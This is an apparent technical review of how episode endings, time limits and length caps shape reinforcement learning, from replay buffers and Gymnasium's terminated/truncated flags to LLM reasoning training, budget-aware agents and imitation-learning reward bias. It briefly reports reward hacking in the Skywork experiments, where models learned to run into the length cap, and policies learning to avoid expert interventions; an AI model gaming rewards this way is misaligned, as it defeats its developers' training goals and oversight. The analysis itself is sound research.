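DQN and many other agents store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it. Each entry contains the state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether the episode ended. If entries do not distinguish a time limit from a real ending, the learner will count the next state's value as zero in the target every time it draws a step where time ran out, even long after the agent has stopped running out of time in that state. Pardo and colleagues argue that badly handled time limits are therefore incompatible with experience replay.

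Pardo and colleagues tested bootstrapping at the time limit on a gridworld from Zhang and Sutton (2017). *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* had used it to show that large replay buffers can badly slow learning. The start and goal are fixed, the agent loses 1 point per step, and the limit is 200 steps. The agent uses tabular Q-learning and moves at random 10% of the time. Without bootstrapping at the limit, performance averaged over 30 seeds fell quickly as the buffer grew, as Zhang and Sutton had reported. With it, the agent learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

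One likely mechanism follows from the negative rewards, which make zero the best possible value in this gridworld. Suppose a move leads to a cell 40 steps from the goal, so its true value without discounting is −41. If the agent has tried the move only once, and time ran out on that attempt, the target is −1, the same as for a move into the goal, so the agent has a reason to try the move again. Further attempts add correct entries to the buffer, but a large buffer keeps the misleading one for longer.

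Zhang and Sutton revised their paper after Pardo's team pointed out the problem. They raised the limit in the gridworld to 5,000 steps, so episodes rarely reached it, and bootstrapped whenever one did. Large buffers still slowed learning. With a table of values, a buffer of 100 entries worked best, and learning slowed as the buffer grew to 100,000. With a neural network, buffers of 100,000 or a million entries never led to the best solution.

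The proposed explanation is that an important discovery may take a long time to influence the agent when the buffer is large. If the learner draws one entry per step from a full buffer of m entries, the chance that it draws a new entry within k steps is 1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. For k = 100, that is 63% in a buffer of 100 entries and 0.1% in a buffer of 100,000.

The two results don't fit together perfectly, perhaps partly because Pardo and colleagues plotted performance against steps, while Zhang and Sutton plotted it against episodes, which vary greatly in length. Hidden time limits probably caused most of the damage in the original 200-step experiment, but they are not the only reason a large buffer can hurt. *Endpoint Replay* still reports some games in which a small buffer does better than a large one.

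### When the missing clock does little harm

Many agents without a clock do reasonably well, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. If the limit is very long, as in Atari games, the agent may rarely reach it. A low discount factor makes the time left matter only near the end. The observation may also contain a substitute for a clock, such as the distance covered or a game timer like the one Sonic policies may use to mark their place in a level.

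A hidden time limit also causes less trouble when the agent rarely sees the same state at different times. A runner who passes each point on a track once, always at about the same moment, produces consistent targets because each point goes with about the same amount of time left. Targets are inconsistent for a pole that stays upright for the whole episode, since the same state recurs with different amounts of time left. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could in principle count steps, but Pardo and colleagues consider it much simpler to supply the time directly.

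In the GitHub discussion *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits*, one developer replied that, as far as they understood, handling time limits properly does not usually make a significant difference. The developer cited no experiment, but the view is plausible for some tasks. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 1,000 steps mainly affects the last tenth of each episode, whereas the 50-step limit in Infinite Cube Pusher affects every step.

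### From one flag to two

For years, standard software made the mistake easy. After every step, OpenAI Gym returned a single flag named "done", which signaled the training program to reset the environment. The reason for the ending was in a separate field that many programmers never read. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that, of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" on 21 July 2022, only TensorFlow Agents handled time limits correctly.

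Version 0.26 of Gym replaced the flag with two, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium kept them. The training loop should reset the environment when either one is true, but only the first should remove the next state's value from the target. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the incorrect and the correct version:

- incorrect: y = r + γ(1 − done)V(s′)
- correct: y = r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′)

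The developers had considered less disruptive designs. TensorFlow Agents replaces "done" with a discount factor that can be zero after a real ending and stay at γ after a cut-off. Another proposal kept "done" but attached extra information to it. The Farama Foundation rejected both mainly because old programs would have kept running while ignoring the difference between endings and cut-offs. Code that expects four return values fails at once when it receives five, so someone has to look at it, though that person can still restore the old mistake by merging the two flags in a single line of code.

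To set the flags correctly, the designer must also decide whether a time limit is part of the task, because the software cannot determine this. Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper, an add-on that counts steps, always reports reaching the limit as a truncation. If the task lasts a fixed time, the designer should report a termination instead and include the time in the observation. Another Gymnasium wrapper does the latter by adding the current step number. Pardo and colleagues point out that the elapsed time is enough if the limit never changes, but that the agent needs the time remaining if the limit varies.

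This default creates a small mismatch between the learner's objective and the benchmark score. The usual score for Hopper is the sum of rewards over at most 1,000 steps, and maximising it includes a dive at the end. A learner that follows the flags is trained to hop indefinitely, so it scores a few points lower on the benchmark but makes the robot more useful.

The documentation isn't entirely consistent about endings other than time limits. Towers and colleagues describe a truncation as an ending based on time, while the Farama Foundation also counts a robot leaving its permitted area as a truncation. If the learner bootstraps when the robot crosses the boundary, leaving carries no penalty. That would be a serious mistake if the boundary were the edge of a cliff, though it may be right if it is only the edge of the laboratory.

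### Wrong endings in both directions

Treating a cut-off as a real ending usually makes value estimates too low when rewards are positive. It can also teach the policy unintended behavior. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tunes a policy while an expert watches and can stop the episode. When the researchers marked these stops as terminations, the policy learned to avoid them even though the added reward was zero everywhere, and its success rate collapsed. This was probably because an early ending also cut off everything else the objective counted. The researchers now mark the stops as truncations, so the learner still uses the value of the next state.

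The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a real ending. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this the most common of the small bugs in computing returns. The book gives a short test for it, which checks that the target equals the reward wherever the ending flag is true. The test catches the bug only if the flag means termination. A program that uses the old merged flag would pass the test but treat every time limit as a real ending.

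*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the correct rule, bootstrapping at time limits but not at true endings, as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience. Stable-Baselines3 added it for such algorithms in July 2021, and later for algorithms like PPO that learn only from fresh data.

RL Baselines3 Zoo, a collection of training settings for Stable-Baselines3, used to add the time to the observations in two families of robot-arm tasks. Its maintainers removed this input in April 2023 because the new replay buffer should handle the time limit. The removal fits the advice of Pardo and colleagues only if the limit isn't part of those tasks, since bootstrapping doesn't teach an agent to hurry before a real deadline.

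### The lost last observation

Even with both flags, the learner needs the right observation to bootstrap from. Most training programs reset the environment automatically, so the observation they return after a cut-off is the first one of the next episode. gxm's *Design Decisions*, the documentation of another environment library, gives this as the reason for also returning the true last state as a second observation. Without that second observation, a learner might assign the value of a fresh start to a car that was stuck against a wall when time ran out.

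PPO is more complicated because it usually combines the errors of many steps. For each step it computes an error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), then adds the later errors to it with shrinking weights. The sum has to stop when an episode ends, or rewards from the next episode would count towards the previous one. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026), a library that speeds up such calculations, sets out the cases separately. A third case occurs when a batch of data ends in the middle of an episode.

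| What follows the step | Value to bootstrap from | Sum over later errors |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | 0 | Stops |
| Truncation | The last observation before the reset | Stops |
| End of the batch, with the episode still running | The next observation | No later errors in the batch |

A program therefore needs one mask that removes the next state's value after a termination and another that stops the sum after either a termination or a truncation. Mistakes here rarely cause a crash and, as Zehnder notes, often produce plausible numbers. Zehnder therefore checks every calculation against a slower, independent version.

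Stable-Baselines3 uses only one mask. According to *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*, when time runs out, the library estimates the value of the saved last observation and adds it, discounted, to the final reward. The modified reward already contains the target r + γV(s′), so the rest of the code can treat the episode as over.

Other fast libraries still don't distinguish true endings from time-limit cut-offs. Zehnder found that PufferLib, which trains agents on very large numbers of parallel simulations, has a single flag for both and no way to supply a value at a cut-off. In December 2025, tlt18 (2025), a contributor to the related driving simulator PufferDrive, reported that the simulator restarted every episode after 91 steps without signalling the ending to the learner, which then treated the start of the next episode as a continuation of the last.

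tlt18 made the resets visible and adopted the Stable-Baselines3 approach of adding a value to the final reward. The true last observation was no longer available, so the new code used the estimate from the step before. One of the project's maintainers commented that a similar shortcut, reusing the last available state, is common and usually good enough, though not correct. In the contributor's test, the agent learned faster, reached a higher final score and had fewer spikes in its training losses. The same update also recovered final rewards that the old code had lost or miscalculated, so the improvement can't be credited to the treatment of time limits alone.

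## Length limits and displayed budgets for language models

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics. The model writes out its reasoning, gives a final answer and earns a reward if the answer is right. To keep training affordable, the software stops any response that reaches a maximum length. This cap is another time limit that the prompt usually doesn't mention. The researchers cited here treat it as a source of noise in the reward or as a budget that the model should use well, and none of them presents the results as a reward leak.

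### What happens at the cap

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how writing this way fits the usual reinforcement learning framework. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches the maximum length. The reward usually comes once, at the end, and the discount factor is usually 1.

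*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. A response that hits the length limit has no final answer, so it scores −1 even if the reasoning was sound and one line short of the result. In most games, an agent that runs out of time keeps the rewards it has already collected, but here a response that is cut off loses the entire reward.

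Bootstrapping at the cut-off, the remedy for simulated robots, requires an estimate of what the unfinished response was worth. Many of these systems have no value network to supply one. They use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or something close to it, which samples a group of responses to each question and compares them with each other. The advantage of response i, with reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

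Training makes every token in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When a truncated response gets a negative advantage, all of its reasoning therefore becomes less likely, including the good parts.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, worked out what the cap does to the objective. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward on a question is

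P(the response finishes) × P(correct, given that it finishes)

The model's reward can rise because it reasons better or because it finishes more often. When the Skywork team began training with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, about 40% of responses hit it. If 60% of the finished responses were correct, the expected reward would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Finishing 90% of the time would raise it to about 0.50, even if accuracy among finished responses fell to 55%.

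In the first 100 training steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because fewer responses hit the length cap, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. Long responses to hard questions may have started to finish within the cap, which could lower accuracy among finished responses even if the reasoning didn't get worse.

### How far the comparison with games goes

A language model's state contains all the tokens the model has written so far, so it shows how far the episode has run, unlike a picture of an upright pole in the balancing task. If the length cap never changes, the state also determines how many tokens remain before the cap, so the Markov property holds. However, the model may not keep track of its length.

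State aliasing can still arise when the length cap changes. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, trained a model at Nvidia on mathematics with a cap of 8K tokens, then raised it to 16K, 24K and 32K. A half-finished solution of 7,900 tokens is almost worthless in the first stage but may be promising in the second, although the text is identical. The same aliasing arises after training if users allow longer responses than training did.

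Language models also have more control over whether they reach the limit. A robot that is walking well can't avoid a cut-off at step 1,000, but a model can stay under the cap by writing less. The cap therefore affects the model's reasoning from the start of a response, which some developers intend.

A system with a value network would come closest to having a reward leak. Near the length cap, the token count alone predicts the coming reward well, so the network could predict failure without evaluating the reasoning.

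### Leaving truncated responses out of the loss

Overlong filtering removes truncated responses from the update by multiplying each advantage Aᵢ by a mask mᵢ, which is 1 if the response finished and 0 if it hit the length cap. He et al. tried computing the group's mean and standard deviation both with and without the truncated responses.

Suppose that in a group of ten responses, four are correct, two are wrong and four hit the cap, with rewards of 1 and 0. The table shows the advantage of each response.

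| Response | No filter | Filter, mean from all ten | Filter, mean from the six that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| Wrong | −0.82 | −0.82 | −1.41 |
| Truncated | −0.82 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, finished responses have a positive average advantage, about 0.54, so training still favours finishing. In the last column their average is zero, so nothing discourages the model from running into the cap. If a response is probably wrong, running into the cap is even better than finishing, because it gives an advantage of 0 instead of the −1.41 for a wrong answer.

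The Skywork experiments fit this calculation. With the filter in the last column, the share of truncated responses rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell, although accuracy among finished responses improved. The Skywork team calls this a form of reward hacking, or raising the measured reward without doing the intended task. Results with the filter in the middle column fell between those with the last column's filter and those with no filter.

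### A penalty that grows with length

Yu and colleagues also proposed a penalty that begins before the cap. If |y| is the length of the response, L the maximum length and Z the width of the penalty zone, the penalty is

- 0, if |y| ≤ L − Z
- ((L − Z) − |y|) / Z, if L − Z < |y| ≤ L
- −1, if |y| > L

With a maximum of 20,000 tokens and a zone of 4,000, the penalty starts at 16,000 tokens. A response of 18,000 tokens gets a penalty of (16,000 − 18,000) / 4,000 = −0.5. The learner adds this to the reward for correctness, so a correct response of that length earns 0.5 and a wrong one −1.5. The long correct response still earns more than a short wrong one, which gets −1.

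Inside the zone, another 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.25. Since a correct and a wrong answer differ by 2, the extra tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. The slope gives the model some warning, but the reward still drops suddenly at the cap. A correct response of exactly 20,000 tokens earns 0, while one that needed a few more tokens is cut off before its answer and earns −2. If the learner also filters out truncated responses, only the sloping part of the penalty has any effect.

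A discount factor below 1 would also favour short responses. With γ = 0.9999, a correct answer is worth 0.61 at the start of a 5,000-token response and 0.37 at the start of a 10,000-token one. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers have rarely tried this with language models.

### Conflicting results on filtering

Yu and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B with responses limited to 20,480 tokens, and a length penalty applied within the last 4,096. They tested it on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, and averaged its scores over 32 attempts at each problem. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Overlong filtering raised the score to 36%, a change that encourages exploration raised it to 38%, and the length penalty raised it to 41%. Two further changes brought it to 50%. Because they added the techniques one after another, the size of each gain may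 depend on the order.

The Nvidia team estimates that such an average over 32 attempts has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the difference between two averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The 6-point difference from filtering is well beyond that, but the 3-point difference from the penalty is borderline. Neither standard deviation includes random variation between training runs.

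The Skywork team found no such benefit. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an 8K cap under each of the three schemes in the table above, and all three versions reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024 when tested with a 32K limit. Training without a filter also shortened responses. In one Skywork model, the first stage of this training reduced the average response on AIME 2024 from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at similar accuracy. Later stages with higher caps made responses longer and more accurate again, so the early penalties apparently did no lasting harm. The team left filtering out of its final method.

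The Nvidia team also used a 7-billion-parameter model, and compared training with and without the filter at each of four length caps. Filtering clearly helped at 8K, where about 30% of responses initially exceeded the cap. The gain was smaller at 16K and almost gone at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without filtering did better on two years of AIME and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The table gives both models' accuracy from the 32K stage.

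| Test | Filter, up to 32K at test | No filter, up to 32K | Filter, up to 64K | No filter, up to 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 48.7% |

The AIME differences are small compared with the noise, but all eight comparisons favour training without the filter. Because they all come from the same two models, one lucky training run could explain the pattern.

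*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Alibaba, found the same trend. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-8B with caps of 8K, 16K and 20K and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. Filtering helped substantially at 8K and much less at 20K.

The real disagreement is therefore about 8K, where the Nvidia and Alibaba teams saw a benefit and the Skywork team didn't. The choice of questions may be one reason. Nvidia's first stage used fairly easy questions, while the Skywork team removed questions its model always solved and added hard ones. On a hard question, a response that hits the cap would more often have been wrong anyway, so penalising it does less harm. This is a guess, since the models and training settings also differed.

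The gain in *DAPO* is also larger than the other studies would suggest for a cap of that size. Yu and colleagues report that filtering made their training much more stable, so filtering may have fixed a problem that was smaller in the other systems.

### Why the benefit shrinks as the cap rises

Suppose a share c of responses hits the cap, and a share q of those would have been correct if the model had finished them. Without a filter, training counts every capped response as a failure. That label is wrong for a share cq of all responses and right for a share c(1 − q). At a low cap, c might be 0.4 and q 0.5, so a fifth of all responses get the wrong label. At a high cap, c might be 0.05 and q 0.1, so only 0.5% of responses get the wrong label, and a filter would discard nine correct labels for every wrong one.

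The Alibaba team gives some evidence that q falls. At a 20K cap, truncated responses were often repeating themselves or unable to stop, whereas at 8K more of them were still reasoning sensibly. The team also found that filtering lowered the share of endless repetition among truncated responses, and suggests that filtering helps a model learn when to end an answer. However, that share would also fall if the model wrote more long, sensible reasoning, and at 20K the models trained with the filter did write longer responses.

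The purpose of the cap also matters. An 8K cap is a training convenience if the finished model may write four times as much. A 32K cap is closer to being part of the task when the tests also allow 32K, because the model has to learn to finish within that limit. The Nvidia results mostly fit the rule for time limits in games, that only a limit belonging to the task should count as a real ending. But the model trained without the filter also did slightly better at 64K, and the Skywork team saw no gain from filtering at 8K.

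Training with a low cap can even improve later accuracy. During Nvidia's 8K stage, the average response shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 44.6%. After the 16K stage, accuracy reached 56.7%, compared with 51.8% for a model that had skipped the 8K stage. The team attributes this to the model first learning to reason concisely, which let it use the extra space for harder problems.

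### Agents that can see their budget

Developers can also tell the model its limit. Yang and colleagues describe LCPO, a training method that puts a target length in the prompt and combines a reward for correctness with a penalty based on length. For agents that search the web or edit software, the limit is often a number of tool calls.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web agents separate allowances for searches and for opening pages. A run ended when the agent answered or used up either allowance. The table shows what Gemini 2.5 Pro did on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard research questions, when it couldn't see its budget.

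| Budget for each tool | Average searches | Runs that reached the search limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.77 | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 13.95 | 0.8% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 14.24 | 0.0% | 12.6% |

The agent made almost the same number of searches with a budget of 30 as with 100. This is expected, because an agent that isn't told its budget behaves the same way until the software stops it. A more serious problem is that, with a budget of 100, it stopped after about 14 searches even though it answered only one question in eight correctly.

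The researchers, most of them at Google, then added a display called Budget Tracker. After every tool result, it shows how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. With a budget of 100, accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 12.6% to 14.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The gain was much larger on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, where Gemini 3 Flash had a limit of 50 tool calls. It solved 36.8% without the display and 55.4% with it, using about the same number of calls on average (46.0 and 45.7). Many runs without the display probably ended in the middle of a repair. Raising the limit to 60 calls, still without displaying it, increased the success rate to 53.2%, which supports this explanation. The limit was part of the task here, so the display served the same purpose as the clock that Pardo and colleagues gave their simulated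 robots.

The improvement can't be attributed to the countdown alone, because Budget Tracker also gives the agent written advice on using tools at different budget levels. Testing an agent with the same advice but false numbers, or no numbers, would show how much the countdown itself contributes.

A countdown could also do harm by making agents stop early or cut corners. The Google team's figures show little sign of this. In simulated customer service with a limit of 10 calls, agents with the display averaged 5.38 calls instead of 6.29, but their success rate rose from 47.8% to 55.5%. In web search with a budget of 10, agents with the display made more searches and visited more pages. However, success rates would not reveal some kinds of shortcuts, such as a software fix that passes the tests but is badly written. The display also includes an instruction to make the best use of resources,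 so a bare countdown might affect agents differently.

Budget Tracker shows the agent its remaining budget but not whether its answer is right, so it doesn't leak reward the way a score display can. An agent trained with one fixed budget might still learn to choose actions based on the remaining count, as a Sonic policy may do with the timer. That can't have happened in these experiments, because the researchers added the display to models that were already trained and didn't train them on it.

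### Estimating what a task still needs

A countdown shows an agent how much of its budget is left, but to decide whether to continue, the agent must also estimate how much the task will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability to estimate in five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7, on box-pushing puzzles, information search, software repair and running a simulated warehouse.

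Each model first worked without a budget limit. The researchers then replayed the record up to each turn, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked it either to estimate a range for how much more it would use or to say that the task was impossible. If the model actually used R more, a range that contains R scores 1 − width/R, with a minimum of 0, and a range that misses R scores 0. For example, if R is 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. The best model averaged only 0.16 on software repair.

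Estimates that missed were more often too low than too high for every model on every task. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run. Fine-tuning a smaller model on the box puzzles raised its accuracy at judging whether it could finish from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further reinforcement learning, though, its estimated ranges contained the true amount only 47% of the time.

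The models gave these estimates on replayed runs, so the experiment doesn't show how a live countdown would change their behaviour. Lin and colleagues did calculate that stopping each run the first time the model judged the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These models therefore wasted more by stopping too late than by giving up too soon.

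## Episode endings as hidden supervision when no reward is given

Some agents receive no reward from the environment and have to work out the goal from demonstrations, human judgements or their own curiosity. When an episode ends can reveal much of that goal. Designers usually end an episode when the agent succeeds or fails, so an ending marks some states as especially good or bad, although it doesn't show which.

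### One bit of information

In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, it has to get an underpowered car up a hill, and the episode ends at the top. Suppose the agent gets the same reward c at every step and nothing after the end. The return of an episode of T steps is then

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

If c is positive, the return grows with T, so the best policy keeps the episode going as long as possible. If c is negative, the best policy ends it as soon as possible. With a reward of 1 per step, the agent therefore learns to balance the pole, and with −1 per step it learns to climb the hill, although neither reward depends on the state.

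The documentation for imitation, a library of algorithms that learn from demonstrations and preferences, points out that a method can solve both tasks by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. Real tasks don't usually have such informative endings, so success on these two is weak evidence that the method could learn a goal from people. A method whose reward formula already has the right sign doesn't even have to learn that bit.

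### The sign built into imitation learning

In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, a discriminator network takes states and actions from an expert's demonstrations and from the learner, and outputs D, the estimated probability that an example came from the expert. The learner's reward rises with D, so training pushes the learner toward behavior that the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's. Researchers have used several formulas for this reward.

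| Reward per step | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, and log D is never positive. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for everything. With −log(1 − D), an agent that stays alive for 100 steps earns 69, and one that finishes the task at step 10 earns 6.9. With log D, the totals are −69 and −6.9. Discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces 69 to 44 and 6.9 to 6.6, but doesn't change which agent does better. The agent therefore has a clear incentive to stay alive under the first formula and to finish early under the second, without having learned anything from the expert.

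Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) ran almost exactly this experiment in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 and used −log(1 − D) as the reward. The robot scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score but better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each state. Hopper's true reward includes 1 point for every step upright, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the robot may have learned little more than to stand still. Even so, reporting such a score as the result of imitation would credit demonstrations that the agent never used.

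Kostrikov and colleagues trace the problem to many imitation algorithms implicitly assigning zero to everything after an episode ends. Zero is correct when the environment supplies the reward, but if the algorithm has to learn the reward, it is an untested assumption about how good it is to have finished.

### Why training the discriminator may not help

The bias can persist even after the discriminator has learned something. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with an example that has a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert moves from the start to the middle and then to the goal. The learner reaches the middle, goes back to the start once, and then follows the expert's route. For each move, an ideal discriminator outputs e/(e + l), where e is the move's share of the expert's steps and l is its share of the learner's.

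| Move | Share of expert's steps | Share of learner's steps | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The discriminator correctly classifies the backward move as one the expert never makes, and gives it no reward. But the detour lets the learner collect the reward for the first move twice. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route gives a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, and the detour gives 2.44. (Kostrikov and colleagues' figures use base-10 logarithms, which shrink all the rewards by the same factor.) The expert's route gives the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73, far lower than researchers normally use.

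If the learner went back and forth forever, the discriminator's output D for the final move would get closer to 1, because only the expert makes that move, and the reward for it would rise. In theory, the reward could eventually rise enough to make finishing the better choice. This would require D to be within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, because the endless loop is worth 34.5 from the middle state. In practice, programs also cap the reward to keep training stable.

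Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) give a simpler argument in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They imagine a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for every expert action and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, the learner can finish and get R, or alternate between wrong and right moves indefinitely. Alternating is at least as good as finishing for any γ of 0.618 or more, and at γ = 0.99 it is worth almost 50R. They call this tendency to prolong the episode survival bias, and the opposite tendency, to end an episode quickly whatever the outcome, termination bias.

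Survival bias also appeared on a more realistic task. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, using 600 demonstrations that people recorded with a virtual-reality headset. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and the usual zero reward at the end of an episode, the arm completely failed to learn the task.

### Learning a reward for the end

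The remedy in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* is to let the discriminator decide how good it is to have finished. When an episode terminates, the program adds a transition to an extra "absorbing" state, which leads only to itself. An additional input is 1 in this state and 0 everywhere else, and all the other inputs are 0. The program adds the state to both the expert's episodes and the learner's, so the discriminator can compare how often each reaches it. If r_a is the learned reward there, the return from the final step becomes

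r_T + γr_a/(1 − γ)

instead of r_T alone. Adding this sum directly made training much less stable, so Kostrikov and colleagues had the value network learn it by bootstrapping.

If the discriminator's output, D, is 0.5 everywhere, including in the absorbing state, an agent now earns 0.69 per step forever. At γ = 0.99 that totals 69 whether the episode ends at step 10 or step 100, so episode length no longer affects the return before training. Training then adjusts the absorbing state's reward to match the expert's behaviour. An expert hopper that never falls never enters the absorbing state, so D becomes low there and falling reduces the return. An expert arm that always reaches its block spends a lot of time in the absorbing state, so D stays high there. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the same human demonstrations.

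However, the endings still reveal the goal. The discriminator receives an input that shows exactly which episodes have ended, and learning one number for that state may be enough to solve the task. According to the imitation documentation, the correction only ensures that all algorithms can exploit the leak equally well. This makes comparisons fairer, but a good score still doesn't show that an algorithm could learn a goal without the endings.

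### Tasks that can end in more than one way

Termination bias is easy to miss if the only way to end an episode is to succeed, so Jena and colleagues tested small grid worlds with several kinds of ending. In GoToDoor, the episode ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent touches either the goal or lava. Empty and DoorKey end early only at the goal, and in DoorKey the agent first has to find a key.

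The table gives success rates over 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. "Fixed" means that the discriminator always output 0.5.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −log(1 − D), trained | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D, fixed | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| log D, trained | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
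| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D), trained | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The always-positive reward failed everywhere, and its episodes ran to the time limit. The fixed negative reward solved Empty perfectly without any demonstrations, so a perfect score there is not evidence of imitation. It never succeeded in RedBlueDoors, as expected if the agent went straight to the blue door. In GoToDoor, the agent apparently went to the nearest door, which should be red about a quarter of the time. The paper's text gives 25%, but its table gives the 38% shown here.

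Jena and colleagues recommend the last formula, which they call a neutral reward because it can be positive or negative. It clearly beats the always-positive reward, but its advantage over a trained log D is less certain. At 60 episodes, a success rate near 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, even without counting variation between training runs, so the gaps of 4 points in GoToDoor and 8 in RedBlueDoors could be due to chance. The 12-point gap in DistShift is more convincing.

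The neutral reward may also be biased early in training. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that an untrained policy is easy to tell from an expert, so D is low almost everywhere at first. At D = 0.1, the neutral reward is −2.2 per step, so an agent can avoid most of the loss by ending the episode at once. Jena and colleagues' proof that the neutral reward avoids termination bias assumes a discriminator that already gives +R for expert actions and −R for all others. Their agents got past this early phase in small grids where an expert needs about ten steps. A robot that falls over in every early episode might have more trouble learning that staying upright eventually brings a positive reward.

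Discriminator-Actor-Critic may have done poorly in GoToDoor because all endings lead to the same absorbing state, which at γ = 0.99 counts for as much as 99 ordinary steps. Opening any door therefore gets the agent most of the expert's reward. But Jena and colleagues had adapted the method to use only fresh data, whereas the original reuses old experience, and this change may also have hurt its performance.

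### Opposite biases in the same algorithm

Two methods can appear to differ in skill when they differ only in the sign of their rewards. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of minimal tests to detect this. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or leave for a terminal state. Each step gives a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave as soon as it can.

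The researchers ran three public implementations of GAIL 15 times each on both tests, with demonstrations from an optimal policy for each test. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random actions on EarlyTerm−, and the third had the opposite results, although all three were nominally the same algorithm. On a task such as Hopper, the first two would start with an advantage that a reader could easily mistake for better imitation.

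Preference learning did badly on these tests for a different reason. Some runs reached the expert's score, but others did no better than random. The implementation compared clips of equal length, which all have the same total reward in these tests. The comparisons therefore gave the reward model no information, so it kept its random initial values, and chance determined whether the agent stayed or left.

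### Why preference learning can't find the sign

This failure is extreme, but part of it applies to any preference method that compares clips of equal length. The predicted probability that a judge prefers one clip depends on the difference between the two clips' total predicted rewards. If clips are 25 steps long, adding a constant b to the reward at every step adds 25b to both totals. The difference doesn't change, so no number of comparisons can determine b.

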